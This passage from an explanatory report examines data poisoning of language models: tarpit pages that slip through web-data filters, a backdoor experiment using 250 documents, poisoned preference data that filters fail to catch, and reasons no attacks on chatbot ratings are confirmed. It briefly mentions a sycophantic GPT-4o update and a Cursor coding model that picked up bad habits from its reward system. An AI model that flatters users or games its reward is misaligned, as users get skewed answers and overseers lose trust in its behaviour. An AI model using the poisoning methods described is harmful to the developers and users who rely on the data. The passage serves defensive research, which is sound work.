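| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM-baseline (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The poison passed two of the filters more often than ordinary text did, mainly because those filters keep only English and just 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. The code result is limited in a different way, because StarCoder2's data comes from public code repositories and somebody would first have to upload the faulty code to one. Even so, the filters clearly select documents by their form and not by whether they are correct.

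The researchers also looked for poison in two parts of FineWeb, a finished, public training dataset. These parts contain more than 443 million documents, and the researchers found one page from one of the tarpits. That is about what we should expect, since Common Crawl had stored 36 of that tarpit's pages in those months and the FineWeb filter lets through about 3% of them.

Zhang and colleagues trained no model on any of this material, so its effect on models is unknown. The Poison Fountain documents probably have much less effect than the same number of documents written to create a backdoor. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents changed a model's behaviour, but all of them taught it the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors cover many subjects and have no common aim, so they resemble careless labelling more than a targeted attack. AI companies'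 own crawlers may have collected far more than 14 documents, but the companies don't publish what they store.

In one test that did involve preference data, the team ran 2,000 of Rando and Tramèr's poisoned conversations and the original versions through the same text filters. The filters kept the two versions at similar rates, never more than 6.4 percentage points apart, and some kept more of the poisoned ones. Developers made these filters for web pages, so the filters shouldn't be expected to detect a reversed label. Anyone who relied on them to clean a preference dataset would get almost no protection.

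The study can't rule out a similar campaign against chatbot ratings. The researchers searched mainly for the names of known tools, and they estimate that they found almost none of the miscellaneous actions that involve no named tool. A post urging people to give false ratings would need no tool, so the search would probably have missed it. The researchers did find posts in pro-AI communities calling for coordinated voting or for reports to Reddit's administrators, but these targeted opponents on Reddit.

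### Why there are no confirmed cases

Outsiders may have made few attempts to poison feedback data. People who rate chatbot answers get no sign that their ratings have any effect, whereas activists who put faulty text on a website can later check a public archive to see whether a crawler took it. Gamblers who bet on a public ranking need to change it by a certain date and gain nothing from a model that a company trains months later. Companies that want chatbots to recommend their products have a clearer motive, but they can also try to influence the web pages that chatbots read, which is legal and shows results sooner.

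Attempts may also have failed unnoticed, because routine pruning and sampling can remove poisoned data before anyone recognises it as an attack.

A successful attack could be equally hard to detect. Hilel and colleagues warn about malicious feedback that is "protocol-compliant", meaning that the attacker uses the rating buttons as the developer intended. There is no break-in to trigger an investigation. If the resulting error concerns a narrow subject, people may take it for an ordinary chatbot mistake.

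Developers may also know of cases that they haven't published. Reporting an attack would embarrass the company and could show other attackers what works. OpenAI did publish a frank account of the GPT-4o update, including an admission that its release notes had not said enough about the changes, but only after it had withdrawn a model that a huge number of people were using. Cursor has described bad habits that its coding model learned from its reward system. None of these cases involved an attacker whom publication might encourage.

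Even a willing developer would find it hard to confirm an attack. It would have to show that certain ratings came from a coordinated group, then retrain the model without them and check whether the unwanted behaviour disappeared. For a large model, it would be much cheaper to just delete the suspicious ratings, but then the developer would never learn whether they had affected the model.

The most likely reasons for the lack of reported attacks on the largest chatbots seem to be that few people have tried and that attempts have failed. In laboratory experiments, ordinary users had to supply a share of the feedback that would be very hard to reach on a service with millions of users. This argument is weaker for small companies that train on a few thousand ratings, which are also less likely to investigate attacks or publish their findings.

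Outside researchers can do little to find out whether private ratings have been poisoned. Zhang and colleagues could count poisoned web pages only because Common Crawl lets anyone search its archive, and no chatbot developer lets outsiders search its users' ratings. Researchers could, however, look for planted triggers or clusters of odd votes on one subject in the votes that Chatbot Arena has released and in the preference datasets that developers download.
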